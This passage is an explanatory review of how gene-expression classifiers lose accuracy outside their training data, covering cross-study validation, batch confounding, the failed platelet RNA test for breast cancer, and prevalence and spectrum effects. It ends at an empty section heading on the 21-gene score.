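
### What a correlation of 0.84 leaves out

Across 18,060 models, internal and external scores had a correlation of 0.84. The consortium had picked one candidate model for each endpoint before the validation, and for these 13 models the correlation was 0.95. The reversed experiment gave similar results for all but three teams, whose new models failed to predict the sex of the myeloma patients, probably because of operator errors.

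Good cross-validation scores mostly didn't collapse on the new data, at least when teams had done the cross-validation properly. This is reassuring, because critics had suspected that many microarray classifiers were fitting noise, which would have caused such a collapse. Where internal scores were far too high, the consortium often found that the team had made errors such as using the held-out samples to help choose genes.

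The consortium plots the internal scores of the 13 candidate models against their external scores, and for most endpoints the internal score is higher. The correlation between the two scores does not measure the size of this drop, because it would still be 1 if every model lost exactly 0.2 on the validation data.

The mix of endpoints also raises the correlation. Sex is easy to predict in both sets and random labels are impossible to predict in either, so a collection of models that includes these endpoints will almost always show a strong correlation. That correlation is much less informative about whether the better of two models for chemotherapy response will still be better on later samples.

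The validation sets were also fairly similar to the training sets. Each dataset used one type of chip, except the neuroblastoma data, which came from different versions of Agilent's chips. The breast cancer models were trained on the first 130 patients in a series and tested on the next 100. Patients did change over time, so the test was not trivial. In the neuroblastoma data, for example, the smaller outcome group for event-free survival grew from 21% to 43%. But MAQC-II mostly measured how well a classifier performs on later samples from the same source, which is easier than performing well at a hospital that buys the classifier from elsewhere.

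### Training on one study and testing on another

Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*, set up that harder test with eight public breast cancer datasets. All the patients had tumours with oestrogen receptors, and the task was to predict how long they would live without the cancer spreading to distant organs. The studies each had 57 to 507 suitable patients, and all used Affymetrix chips, according to Bernau's doctoral thesis, *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data* (2014).

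For each of six algorithms, the researchers filled in an eight-by-eight grid, where the row is the study that supplied the training data and the column is the study that supplied the test data. The 56 cells off the diagonal hold external scores. The diagonal cells, where both studies are the same, hold the results of 4-fold cross-validation.

The scores are C-indexes, the survival version of the AUC. A C-index is the probability that, of two patients, the one who relapsed first had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing gives 0.5.

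Models trained on two of the eight studies had C-indexes of about 0.5 when tested on the other studies, as did models trained on the other studies when tested on these two. They were the two smallest studies, and Bernau suggests that their size, larger tumours or a higher share of patients with cancer in the lymph nodes may explain the low scores. With these two removed, cross-validation still gave C-indexes about 0.06 higher than tests on other studies.

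A difference of 0.06 in the C-index is substantial. Suppose half the patients are at high risk and half at low risk, and a model sorts them perfectly. At any moment, the high-risk patients are 2.7 times as likely to relapse. In half of all pairs, both patients belong to the same group, so the model has a 0.5 probability of ranking them correctly. In the other half, the high-risk patient relapses first with a probability of 2.7/3.7, or 0.73. The C-index is the average of the two, about 0.62. Raising it by 0.06 would require the high-risk patients to be 5.4 times as likely to relapse, twice the original ratio.

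Bernau also ran 1,000 simulations, each with eight artificial studies based on the real ones. Here the gap was wider, with average C-indexes of about 0.65 in cross-validation and 0.55 across studies. The simulations also generated new patients from the same study, and models did slightly better on these than cross-validation had predicted. Cross-validation therefore overestimated performance only for patients from other studies.

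A study's cross-validation score was a poor guide to how well its model performed in other studies. For ridge regression, which keeps every gene but shrinks the weights, the correlation between the two was only 0.2. The correlation between a study's cross-validation score and how well other studies' models performed on its patients was −0.33. With only six studies, both estimates are imprecise, but neither is evidence of a strong link.

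The ranking of the algorithms changed as well. In the simulations, the CoxBoost algorithm ranked about two places lower across studies than in cross-validation, which suggests that it adapts more closely to the peculiarities of its training study. On the real data, agreement between the two rankings ranged from moderate (0.6) to almost none (0.07), depending on how Bernau summarised the grid. The differences between algorithms were small, though, compared with the overall drop in performance from cross-validation to cross-study testing, so the drop is probably the greater concern for anyone using these models.

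### Does training on several studies help?

A pattern that appears in several studies is less likely to be specific to one laboratory, so combining studies for training ought to help. Buness, Ruschhaupt and colleagues (2009), in *Classification across gene expression microarray studies*, tested this on 932 breast tumours from four studies. They compared four existing classifiers and one of their own, which uses comparisons between pairs of genes. They used data that depended on each gene's rank within its sample, so an overall shift or change of scale should have had little effect.

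Within a single study, the average error was 9% for oestrogen-receptor status and 14% for telling low-grade from high-grade tumours. On a study left out of the training, the errors rose to 18% and 22%, even when the classifiers were trained on all the other studies. Adding more training studies lowered the error only slightly.

The 18% error for receptor status is only slightly better than calling every tumour positive, which would have been wrong about 22% of the time because that share of the tumours had no oestrogen receptors. The two grades were closer to equal in number, so always choosing the larger group would have been wrong about 45% of the time. The classifiers therefore kept most of their advantage over guessing for grade but lost most of it for receptor status.

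This is odd, because receptor status was one of the easier endpoints in MAQC-II. The difference in platforms probably explains it. One of the four studies recorded two-colour ratios and the others one-colour intensities, and the error for receptor status varied widely in that study. The gene-pair method of Buness and colleagues, which was designed to handle such differences, had an average error of 13% for receptor status and 20% for grade. If a different method can recover much of the lost accuracy from the same data, the data still contained the information needed for classification, and a misplaced threshold probably caused some of the errors.

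The data held less information about survival in ovarian cancer. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Waldron and colleagues compared published gene signatures for late-stage disease across many datasets. *Decentralized Learning Framework of Meta-Survival Analysis for Developing Robust Prognostic Signatures* later used their code to rebuild the same groups of patients, leaving out one dataset because its article had been retracted. It compared a new signature, developed from several datasets, with the ten best earlier signatures, another published risk score and a model trained on the merged data.

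The new signature had an average C-index of 0.62, and the others averaged between 0.55 and 0.61, so simply pooling the data did not produce a much better predictor. Each average excluded the signature's own training data. In the example of two equal risk groups, a C-index of 0.55 would mean that high-risk patients are about 1.5 times as likely as low-risk patients to die at any moment, and 0.61 would mean about 2.6 times. That is a real difference between groups, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one patient.

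### Is the best internal score enough to choose a model?

Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024) seem to disagree with Bernau. In *Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection*, they conclude that a good cross-validation score is enough to tell which model will do well elsewhere.

One study tested the common belief that classifiers with fewer genes perform better on data from other sources. It used RNA-seq data from 9,074 tumours in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection, and from 1,402 cancer cell lines. For each of about 70 cancer genes, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from gene expression whether the gene was mutated. The main algorithm was the lasso, a form of logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. A stronger penalty leaves fewer genes in the model.

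For each cancer gene, they chose two versions of the model using data held out from the training source. One was simply the version with the best score. The other was the smallest version whose score was within one standard error of the best. The best models typically used about 100 genes, and the small ones about ten. Then they tested both somewhere new:

| Trained on | Tested on | Best model did better | Small model did better | Same model |
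|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Cell lines | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Cell lines | Tumours | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| All but one type of cancer | The type left out | 135 | 130 | 26 |

None of the differences between the two selection methods was statistically significant. Neural networks gave similar results, except that very small ones did badly. So there is no sign that smaller signatures generally perform better on independent samples. But there is also little sign that the extra points on the held-out data carried over to those samples, so a laboratory that wants a cheap test could reasonably choose the ten-gene version.

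The results of Crawford and colleagues are mostly compatible with Bernau's. Crawford and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of one kind of model, while Bernau compared different algorithms. Crawford and colleagues also asked which model to choose, and the best available model can still lose a lot of accuracy. Their own classifiers, when trained on cell lines, did worse on tumours for most of the genes, perhaps partly because there were far fewer cell lines to learn from. Those trained on tumours typically lost almost no accuracy on cell lines.

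One disagreement remains, over whether cross-validation is sufficient. In Bernau's simulations, cross-study testing recovered the true order of the algorithms better than cross-validation did. With the two outlying studies removed, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.8 for cross-study testing and 0.6 for cross-validation. Crawford and colleagues did not try choosing models by their scores in other studies, so their results don't rule out that this works better. Consistent with Bernau's results, CU Anschutz's summary of their paper (2025) recommends testing generalisation directly whenever possible and relying on cross-validation otherwise.

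Rankings can also be fairly stable when the models differ enough. *Improving Breast Cancer Survival Analysis through Competition-Based Multidimensional Modeling* compared 60 survival models, built by combining 15 sets of inputs with four algorithms and trained on 500 METABRIC patients. The models' original test scores correlated at 0.87 with their scores on 988 other METABRIC patients, and at 0.76 with their scores on 102 patients from a separate study. The 15 sets of inputs probably produced some clearly good and some clearly bad models, whose order is easier to preserve than that of six similar algorithms.

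### Subtype classifiers that kept working

The most encouraging results come from classifying tumour subtypes. In *Classification of non-TCGA cancer samples to TCGA molecular subtypes*, Ellrott, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 8,791 TCGA tumours to recognise 106 subtypes across 26 groups of cancers. They used five machine-learning approaches and five types of data, including gene expression, DNA mutations and chemical marks on DNA. They produced 412,585 models and published 737 for others to use. For most groups of cancers, using more than about ten measurements brought little improvement.

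They then tested their breast cancer models on two outside datasets chosen to be difficult. METABRIC used microarrays, whereas TCGA's expression data came from sequencing. AURORA was small, and its samples had been preserved in formalin and paraffin. After the team transformed the METABRIC data, the predictions agreed closely with the subtypes that METABRIC's researchers had assigned, and performance on AURORA was similar. Most disagreements involved tumours that did not fit clearly into any subtype. One model also gave its predictions for such tumours lower confidence, which would help a doctor decide when not to rely on it.

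Ellrott and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size that contained mostly typical tumours, mostly atypical ones, or the natural mixture. Models trained on the natural mixture agreed best with METABRIC's labels. Excluding atypical tumours during curation therefore seems to make a classifier worse, although McCall and colleagues found that removing poor-quality arrays can improve one.

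The external tests covered only breast cancer, not the other 25 groups. Two reservations about Shukla and colleagues' similar result also apply here. Gene expression defines the breast subtypes, and a hospital with a single biopsy may not be able to transform its data as the researchers did.

### Which predictions transfer

| Study | Task | Internal score | External score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | Breast cancer subtype | 96.7% accuracy | 94.2% accuracy |
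| Buness and colleagues | Oestrogen-receptor status | 91% accuracy | 82% accuracy |
| Buness and colleagues | Low or high tumour grade | 86% accuracy | 78% accuracy |
| MAQC Consortium | 11 endpoints, without the random labels | Higher than external for most | Matthews coefficient 0.13 to 0.97 |
| Bernau | Spread of breast cancer, simulated | C-index 0.65 | C-index 0.55 |
| Bernau | Spread of breast cancer, real patients | C-index about 0.06 above external | C-index about 0.06 below internal |
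| *Decentralized Learning Framework* | Ovarian cancer survival, earlier models | Not compared | C-index 0.55 to 0.61 |

Classifiers for sex, tumour subtype and receptor status transfer best. Each of these traits is associated with large differences in the activity of certain genes, and those differences vary little between hospitals. In MAQC-II, the teams' gene lists also overlapped more for endpoints that were easy to predict. But the receptor status result in Buness and colleagues' study shows that even a strong signal can give wrong calls if the new data are on a different scale.

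Classifiers that predict survival or response to treatment perform poorly in independent studies, partly because gene expression predicts these outcomes less well to begin with. Whether a patient relapses depends on the treatment, the stage of the disease and a good deal of luck, as well as on the tumour's RNA. For some clinical endpoints in MAQC-II, gene expression models did not seem to do much better than models that used only ordinary clinical information.

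*Selection Instability and External Performance of Transcriptomic Models* (2026) found much the same in patients who had surgery for lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer. It compared gene-based survival models with a clinical model that used only age, sex and stage. When the researchers repeated the gene selection on resampled versions of their training data, most runs selected no genes. With several other settings, some versions appeared to improve on the clinical model in one outside group of patients, but none had a lower prediction error in all four outside groups.

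## How can a classifier learn the laboratory instead of the disease?

In the studies so far, cross-validation usually overstated a classifier's accuracy by a moderate amount. The overestimate can be far larger if one laboratory supplies most of the cases and another supplies most of the controls. Differences between the laboratories are then also differences between the classes, a problem called confounding, and a classifier can score well just by recognising where a sample came from.

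Suppose laboratory A supplies 90 cases and 10 controls, and laboratory B supplies 10 cases and 90 controls. One gene is unrelated to the disease, but its readings are always high in laboratory A and low in laboratory B because the laboratories use different enzymes. In the combined data, a high reading usually goes with the disease, so the classifier learns to call high readings positive.

| Laboratory | Cases | Controls | The gene reads | The classifier calls | Correct |
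|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | High | Everyone positive | 90 of 100 |
| B | 10 | 90 | Low | Everyone negative | 90 of 100 |
| C (new) | 50 | 50 | High | Everyone positive | 50 of 100 |

Random cross-validation gives this rule an accuracy of 90%. Each test portion contains samples from both laboratories in roughly the original proportions, so the gene works as well there as in the training portion. Nested cross-validation also gives 90%, because it guards against chance associations, and this gene's association with the disease is not one of them. But in laboratory C the gene has the same measured level in everyone, and accuracy falls to 50%.

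The laboratory gene can also keep better genes out of the classifier. A gene that reflects the disease and classifies 80% of samples correctly in any laboratory would rank below the laboratory gene in the training data.

Confounding can easily arise when a hospital collects tumours for years and adds healthy volunteers later, or when researchers combine their own patients with controls from someone else's public data. In the early 2000s, developers advertised a blood test for ovarian cancer based on protein patterns, but they had largely run the patient and control samples on different days. After critics pointed this out, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test until it had further validation.

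### Simulations where the truth is known

With real patients, it is hard to tell how much of a classifier's score comes from the laboratory. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, therefore simulated data in which they controlled both the disease signal and the batch effect. To get realistic readings, they drew samples from the gene-expression data of a colon cancer trial, PETACC-3, and assigned them at random to two equal groups. They then divided the training samples between two batches and added a batch effect to some of the genes. They also made a share of the genes differ between the groups in some settings, and none in others.

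They used four levels of confounding: none, where both batches had the same mix of the two groups; intermediate; strong; and full, where each batch held only one group.

At each level they trained logistic regression, support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours and random forests. They chose genes either with the lasso, which weighs all the genes together, or with a Wilcoxon test, which compares the two groups one gene at a time. They estimated each classifier's error by nested cross-validation, then measured it on new data with equal groups and no batch effect. They repeated this after correcting the training data with ComBat, a common method that shifts and rescales each gene's values within each batch. The four types of classifier behaved similarly, and the table compares their cross-validation results with their results on new data.

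| Confounding | No real signal | No real signal, corrected | Real signal | Real signal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About right | About right | About right | About right |
| Intermediate | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | About right | About right |
| Strong | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
| Full | Far too optimistic | Often far too pessimistic | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |

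When there was no real signal, the error on new data stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, at every level of confounding. The cross-validation error was also about 50% without confounding, but it fell as confounding increased and reached 0% with full confounding, so a classifier that was only guessing would have looked perfect to a researcher.

A real disease signal gives some protection, because genes that reflect the disease can be selected ahead of those that reflect the batch. Under mild confounding, most genes selected by the lasso truly differed between the groups. The Wilcoxon test selected many batch genes, and classifiers built from its selections performed worse. Soneson and colleagues suspect this is because the test scores each gene separately, so a set of genes that shift together with the batch can all rank highly. The lasso tends to keep only a few genes from such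 a set.

Real breast tumour data gave results similar to the simulations. When two batches contained similar shares of receptor-positive tumours, training on one batch and testing on the other lowered the median accuracy by at most six percentage points. But when all the receptor-negative training samples came from one batch and all the positive ones from the other, classifiers did much worse on tumours with the opposite pairing of batch and receptor status. A batch effect alone may therefore do little harm when the signal is as strong as receptor status, and most of the harm comes from the overlap between batches and classes.

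### Why correcting the data first can fail

When there was a real signal and confounding was mild, ComBat reduced the classifiers' errors on new data and helped them use more of the right genes. With heavier confounding, cross-validation scores were still misleading after ComBat, in two ways.

When batch and group are fully confounded, equalizing each gene's average across the two batches also equalizes it across the two groups. Suppose that, after this correction, a gene averages 0.1 units higher in group 2 than in group 1 in four-fifths of the samples. It must then average 0.4 units lower in group 2 in the remaining fifth, because the overall difference is zero. A classifier trained on the larger part will assign many of the held-out samples to the wrong group, which is why the cross-validation error often rose well above 50%.

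At the lower levels of confounding, Soneson and colleagues gave ComBat each sample's group label so that it would preserve the differences between groups, but it also preserved part of the batch effect.

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, explain a related problem, which laboratories A and B can illustrate. To separate the effect of the disease from that of the laboratory, one has to compare cases with controls inside each laboratory. If a gene's readings have a variance of σ², the estimated difference between cases and controls has these variances:

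- Within one laboratory: σ² × (1/90 + 1/10) = σ²/9
- Averaged over both laboratories: σ²/18
- With the laboratories ignored: σ² × (1/100 + 1/100) = σ²/50

The corrected data look like 100 cases and 100 controls from a single laboratory, so any later analysis assumes that the difference between the case and control means has a variance of σ²/50. The true variance is σ²/18, which is what 36 cases and 36 controls from one laboratory would give. Because the analysis underestimates the variance, a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 24% of the genes that have no real difference between cases and controls. Collecting more samples in the same proportions would not lower that percentage. Cross-validation does not reveal the problem if the data were corrected before being split, because the training and test portions share the same error in the estimated laboratory effect.

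Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone with a generic version, in which several chips held samples treated with only one of the two drugs. They found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs when they corrected the data with ComBat before testing each gene, but only 11 when they instead included the chip in the statistical test.

### The platelet test for breast cancer

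Platelets are the cell fragments that help blood to clot. They have no nucleus but carry some RNA, and earlier studies had found that this RNA differs between people with and without cancer. The researchers called the platelets "tumour-educated platelets" and in 2015 reported 96% accuracy in detecting cancer, using test samples from the same collection as the training samples.

Liefaard, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, tried to build such a test for breast cancer. They used RNA sequencing, but the same problem can occur with microarrays. Their blood samples came from 266 women with breast cancer and 212 without, at six hospitals in the Netherlands, Austria and the United States. The hospitals all followed one published protocol for isolating platelets, and one laboratory in Amsterdam extracted and sequenced the RNA.

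The team trained two classifiers on 71% of the women. One was the support vector machine that the protocol prescribes, with a search algorithm to tune its settings. The other was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks the genes' weights and drops many genes. Both had an AUC of 0.85 on the remaining 29%.

The researchers then ran an independent test on 37 new cases and 36 controls of similar age. The Netherlands Cancer Institute, one of the original six hospitals, had collected all of these samples later under the same protocol. The researchers did not know which women had cancer when they made their predictions, and a third party matched the predictions to the diagnoses. The AUC was 0.55 for the support vector machine and 0.54 for the elastic net.

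Most of the women who served as controls in the original dataset came from the VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam, while the cases came mainly from the Cancer Institute and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. On average, the hospital explained 19% of the variance in a gene's expression and cancer explained 14%, with 67% left unexplained. The split between hospital and cancer is uncertain because the two overlapped so much.

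A rough calculation shows how well the hospital alone could predict the diagnosis. In a later analysis, the team used 94 cases from Boston, and 6 cases and 149 controls from the VU center. If these were all the samples from those two hospitals, as they appear to be, the other four supplied 166 cases and 63 controls. A rule that ignored gene expression and called every woman from the VU center healthy and every other woman a cancer patient would then have been right for 409 of the 478 women, or 86%. Its AUC would have been 0.84, almost the same as the classifiers'.

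An AUC of 0.85 was therefore weak evidence that the classifiers had detected cancer. They may not have used the hospital, and the support vector machine's training included a step meant to remove hospital effects. In the independent test, every sample came from one hospital, so the classifiers could not use differences between hospitals.

Since one laboratory did all the sequencing, the differences between hospitals probably arose earlier, in how staff handled the blood. The protocol allowed staff to wait up to 48 hours before isolating the platelets. The Cancer Institute usually took 2 to 6 hours and the VU center 12 to 24, and they used tubes of different sizes. Earlier work had found that platelet activation increases as blood stands, and the expression of genes involved in it differed strongly between the two hospitals, even among healthy women.

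### Could something else explain the failure?

Only 19% of the new patients had stage III or IV cancer, compared with 37% of the patients in the internal test. The elastic net detected these advanced cancers more easily, with an internal AUC of 0.91 for stages III and IV and 0.81 for stages I and II. Weighting these figures by the new mix of stages gives an expected AUC of about 0.83, so the difference in stage explains very little of the drop.

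Age may have played a larger part. The women in the independent test were about ten years older than those in the internal test, with median ages of 60 for cases and 62 for controls. Cases and controls were also less well matched for age in the internal test, where the youngest quarter of controls were 24 or younger, compared with 44 or younger for the youngest quarter of cases. A classifier that picked up signs of youth could have gained some accuracy in the internal test and lost it in the independent one, but the published figures don't show how much.

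Chance probably doesn't explain a drop this large. The 95% confidence interval for the support vector machine's AUC was 0.42 to 0.69 in the independent test, entirely below the interval in the internal test, which began at 0.79. But the independent test included only 73 women, too few to tell whether the classifier was weak or useless.

A classifier can also perform poorly on later samples from the same hospital that supplied its training data. Liefaard and colleagues trained an elastic net only on the Cancer Institute's earlier samples and tested it on the institute's later ones. Its AUC was 0.62, and it detected only 27% of the cancers. Either sample handling had changed over time, or the platelets carried too little information about breast cancer for a classifier trained on one hospital's samples. Platelet activation genes were less active in the later samples, which supports the first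 explanation. The second is also plausible, because the genes the classifiers relied on were not the ones that differed most between women with and without cancer.

Later work by the method's developers is relevant to this dispute but does not settle it. Four months after the breast cancer paper, they published *Tumor-educated platelet blood tests for Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer detection and management* (Antunes-Ferreira, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2023). A review, *Tumor-educated platelets in cancer diagnostics and prognostics* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports that the developers' lung cancer classifier had an AUC of 0.88 on 558 independent samples. It also reports that their earlier test for 18 types of cancer detected 64% of all the cancers but only about 40% of breast cancers. The method may therefore work better for some cancers than for others, and breast cancer is probably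 one of the harder ones to detect.

Two of the developers, Myron Best and Sjors In 't Veld, also worked on *The impact of leukocyte-associated RNA retention on platelet RNA-based cancer detection* (Sieczczyński, Pastuszak and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the amount of RNA from leftover white blood cells in 2,351 platelet samples. A model that used only the hospital and the number of RNA fragments sequenced explained 87% of the variation in this amount, compared with 22% for a model that used age, sex and cancer.

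That supports Liefaard and colleagues' complaint that the protocol leaves too much room for differences in handling. However, adding the white-cell estimate to a cancer classifier barely raised its AUC, from 0.9247 to 0.9249, so white cells may matter little for detecting cancer in those data. In their main comparison, Sieczczyński and colleagues divided the samples at random within each cancer type and stage, so the same hospitals could supply both training and test samples. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would do at a new hospital.

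### How to check for a laboratory signal

The simplest check is a table counting the samples of each class from each laboratory, which takes minutes and needs no gene expression data. *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* (Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani, 2012) includes such a table for a collection of brain scans from eight research centres. In Pittsburgh, 8 of 97 young people had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), compared with 46 of 94 at the Kennedy Krieger Institute.

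The imbalance between centres is easy to underestimate from accuracy alone. People without ADHD were in the majority at all eight centres, so guessing the most common class at each centre means calling everyone healthy, which gives 62% accuracy. But ranking people by how common ADHD was at their centre gives an AUC of 0.63, so a classifier with that AUC may have learned nothing about the brain. When Olivetti and colleagues removed the biases from centres and from repeated scans of the same person, accuracy fell so much that they had to revise most of their conclusions.

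A second check is to train a classifier to predict the laboratory using only people of one class, because otherwise it could predict the laboratory from the disease. Jopek, Pastuszak and colleagues (2024), in *Improving platelet-RNA-based diagnostics*, did this with healthy donors from the developers' public platelet data. They trained a logistic regression on 60% of the donors to distinguish those at the Netherlands Cancer Institute from the rest, and it classified the other 40% perfectly. Only about 9% of the donors came from the institute, so labelling every donor "elsewhere" would have been about 91% accurate, but the AUC was also perfect. Of 5,346 RNA transcripts, 4,916 differed between the institute's donors and the others.

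The institute's samples also contained more haemoglobin RNA, a sign of burst red blood cells. Jopek and colleagues suspected processing errors and removed all of the institute's samples, which raised the share of cancers their best model detected from 64% to 68%, at a specificity of 99%. Processing errors could also explain the failed breast cancer test, since all of its samples came from the same institute.

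The evidence for damaged samples is mixed, though. Liefaard and colleagues looked for contamination by red and white blood cells in their later samples and found no sign that it explained the poor results. Jopek and colleagues suspected that processing at the institute had activated the platelets, but Liefaard and colleagues found activation genes less active there than at the VU center or in Boston.

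Batch effects are so common in gene expression data that the laboratory can often be predicted from them, but this does not mean that a disease classifier relies on them. The check matters most when the proportions of the classes differ between laboratories. A more direct test is to calculate the disease classifier's AUC separately within each laboratory. For the gene in the first example, the AUC is 0.90 when the laboratories are combined but 0.5 within each one.

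The strictest check is to hold out whole laboratories, as Buness and colleagues did with whole studies. Normalisation, batch correction and the choice of genes must also exclude the test laboratory's data. Hornung, Causeur and Bernau studied one way to do this, "addon normalization", which estimates the settings from the training data and applies them unchanged to the test data.

Each test laboratory also needs both cases and controls. When Liefaard and colleagues trained on samples from the Cancer Institute alone and tested on samples from Boston and the VU center, the AUC was 0.65. The classifier called all 100 cases and 146 of the 149 controls positive. Nearly all the cases were from Boston and all the controls were from the VU center, so the AUC could partly reflect a difference between the two hospitals.

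These checks can only find batches that someone has recorded. Some hospitals in the platelet study had not recorded how long the blood stood before processing, so the team could not test whether the delay explained the differences. Holding out hospitals would also miss changes within one hospital over time, such as those the Cancer Institute's later samples suggest. If collection dates are known, researchers can look for such changes by training on earlier samples and testing on the most recent ones.

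## What happens when the patients are different?

Even if every hospital handled and measured its samples identically, a classifier's results would vary between hospitals because the patients differ. The disease may be rarer than it was in the training data. The patients may be older, less ill, or have a disease that was absent from the training data. The relationship between gene expression and the outcome may also differ, for instance because patients now take a drug that stops the most aggressive tumours from returning. Simple arithmetic can correct for a rarer disease, but if the relationship between gene expression and the outcome has changed, the classifier's weights are wrong.

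### How common the disease is

Sensitivity describes only people who have the disease and specificity only people who don't, so neither depends on how many of each there are. A doctor looking at a positive result needs a different figure, the probability that this patient is ill. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease:

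PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Here are the results for 1,000 people and a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| Prevalence | Ill, test positive | Not ill, test positive | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
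| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is 90% and the AUC is the same in every row. Training sets tend to resemble the top of the table. In the leukaemia dataset GSE9476, for example, 41% of the samples came from people with the disease.

Predicted probabilities also depend on prevalence. The three-gene classifier gave sample 2 a probability of 0.73, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If half the training patients had cancer but only 5% of a clinic's patients do, the odds must be divided by 19. The probability falls to 0.13, and at a threshold of 0.5 the call changes from positive to negative. This correction works only if the three genes' expression levels are distributed as they were in the training data, both among patients with cancer and among those without.

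Rao, Popper and colleagues (2022), in *A robust host-response-based signature distinguishes bacterial and viral infections*, give a real example. They developed a blood test that measures eight genes to tell bacterial infections from viral ones, so that doctors can avoid giving antibiotics to people with a virus. They tested it on feverish patients in Laos and Nepal:

| | Laos | Nepal |
|---|---|---|
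| Patients | 230 | 111 |
| Share with a bacterial infection | 46.1% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| "Bacterial" results that are right | 87.2% | 92.9% |
| "Viral" results that are right | 96.5% | 70.4% |

The test was less accurate in Nepal, but a "bacterial" result was more likely to be correct because most of the patients there had bacterial infections. About three in ten "viral" results were wrong, and those patients might have gone without antibiotics they needed. If the test had the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where only 10% of feverish patients had a bacterial infection, 99% of "viral" results would be correct, but only 30% of "bacterial" results would be.

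### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Sensitivity and specificity depend on which ill and which healthy people take the test, though not on prevalence. Curated datasets often compare people who clearly have a disease with people who are clearly well. Patients at a clinic include people with early disease, doubtful cases and people with other illnesses that cause the same symptoms. The resulting change in accuracy is called a spectrum effect.

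Suppose a cancer classifier detects 95% of advanced tumours and 60% of early ones, and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people and 30% of people with an inflammatory disease. If the curated data contain only advanced tumours and healthy volunteers, its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. In a clinic where 80% of the cancers are early and half of the people without cancer have an inflammatory disease, sensitivity falls to 67% and specificity to 82.5%. If 5% of the clinic's patients have cancer, 17% of positive results are correct, compared with the 50% expected from the curated data.

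The platelet classifier of Liefaard and colleagues showed part of this effect, with a higher AUC for advanced cancers than for early ones. Rao and colleagues found a larger effect in four older blood signatures for telling bacterial from viral infections. The data used to develop these signatures included no patients infected with bacteria that live inside human cells. Such bacteria cause typhoid and scrub typhus, which are common reasons for fever in parts of Asia and rare in Europe and North America. The immune system responds to these bacteria partly with interferon, as it does to viruses, so the two kinds of infection change gene expression in similar ways.

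The researchers tested the signatures on up to 64 public datasets from 20 countries. The AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 for bacteria that live outside cells and from 0.61 to 0.83 for bacteria that live inside them. The AUC of a 120-gene signature fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.61, and that of a seven-gene signature fell the least, from 0.91 to 0.83.

An AUC is an average over pairs of patients, so a hospital's figure depends on its mix of infections. In the Nepalese group, 71 of the 86 bacterial infections were caused by bacteria that live inside cells. With that mix, and the same viral patients, the AUC of the 120-gene signature would be about 0.65. A hospital that saw only bacterial infections that live outside cells would get 0.85 from the same test, even with no technical difference between the hospitals.

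Combining 64 datasets could have introduced errors, so Rao and colleagues also measured 61 samples from Laos on a single type of array. The four signatures had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.78 for distinguishing infections by bacteria that live inside cells from viral infections. Three of them had AUCs more than 0.15 higher for other bacteria, but only six patients had those infections.

The new eight-gene signature came from training data that included both kinds of bacteria, and it was almost equally accurate for both, with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.962 in Laos and 0.910 and 0.915 in Nepal. Including the missing patients in the training data therefore seems to have solved this problem.

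The patients in the two validation groups were still easier to classify than those in a real clinic. All of them had laboratory-confirmed infections, but most people with an acute infection never have it confirmed. Neither group included anyone with malaria or tuberculosis, which can also begin with a fever. The researchers also chose the cut-off separately for each group after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates the sensitivities and specificities.

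### Age, sex and country

In the independent public datasets, the AUC of the eight-gene signature was between 0.94 and 0.96 for both sexes and between 0.95 and 0.96 across racial groups. It varied more with age, from 0.88 to 0.97. *Systematic comparison of published host gene expression signatures for bacterial/viral discrimination* tested 28 earlier signatures on 4,589 people from 47 studies and found that the signatures performed worse in children than in adults.

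The results by race rest on limited data, because only 1,376 (33%) of the 4,200 samples that Rao and colleagues collected included the patient's race. Anyone who trains a classifier on such archives usually can't check whether it works equally well for patients of different races.

The same score can also correspond to different probabilities of bacterial infection in different groups, even when the AUCs are similar. Among the 1,053 samples with information on age, race and sex, older patients and Black patients were more likely to have a bacterial infection than others with the same score. This difference may only reflect which patients each study recruited.

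Tuberculosis signatures have had mixed success across countries. Rao and colleagues cite one that was trained on data from a single country and failed in other countries on the same continent. They also cite a three-gene signature that was trained on data from several countries, held up in later studies and is now part of a rapid test. Two signatures are too few to prove that more varied training data made the difference, but they cite a similar pattern for sepsis.

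The team's own signature separated tuberculosis from viral infections with an AUC of 0.91. However, the tuberculosis and viral patients came from different studies, so the signature could have been detecting differences between the studies rather than between the diseases. To check, the team applied it to the healthy controls from the two sets of studies and got an AUC of 0.51, no better than chance. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the normalisation method had used healthy controls to align the datasets, so the controls were almost bound to look alike.

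### The 21-gene score in Black and White women

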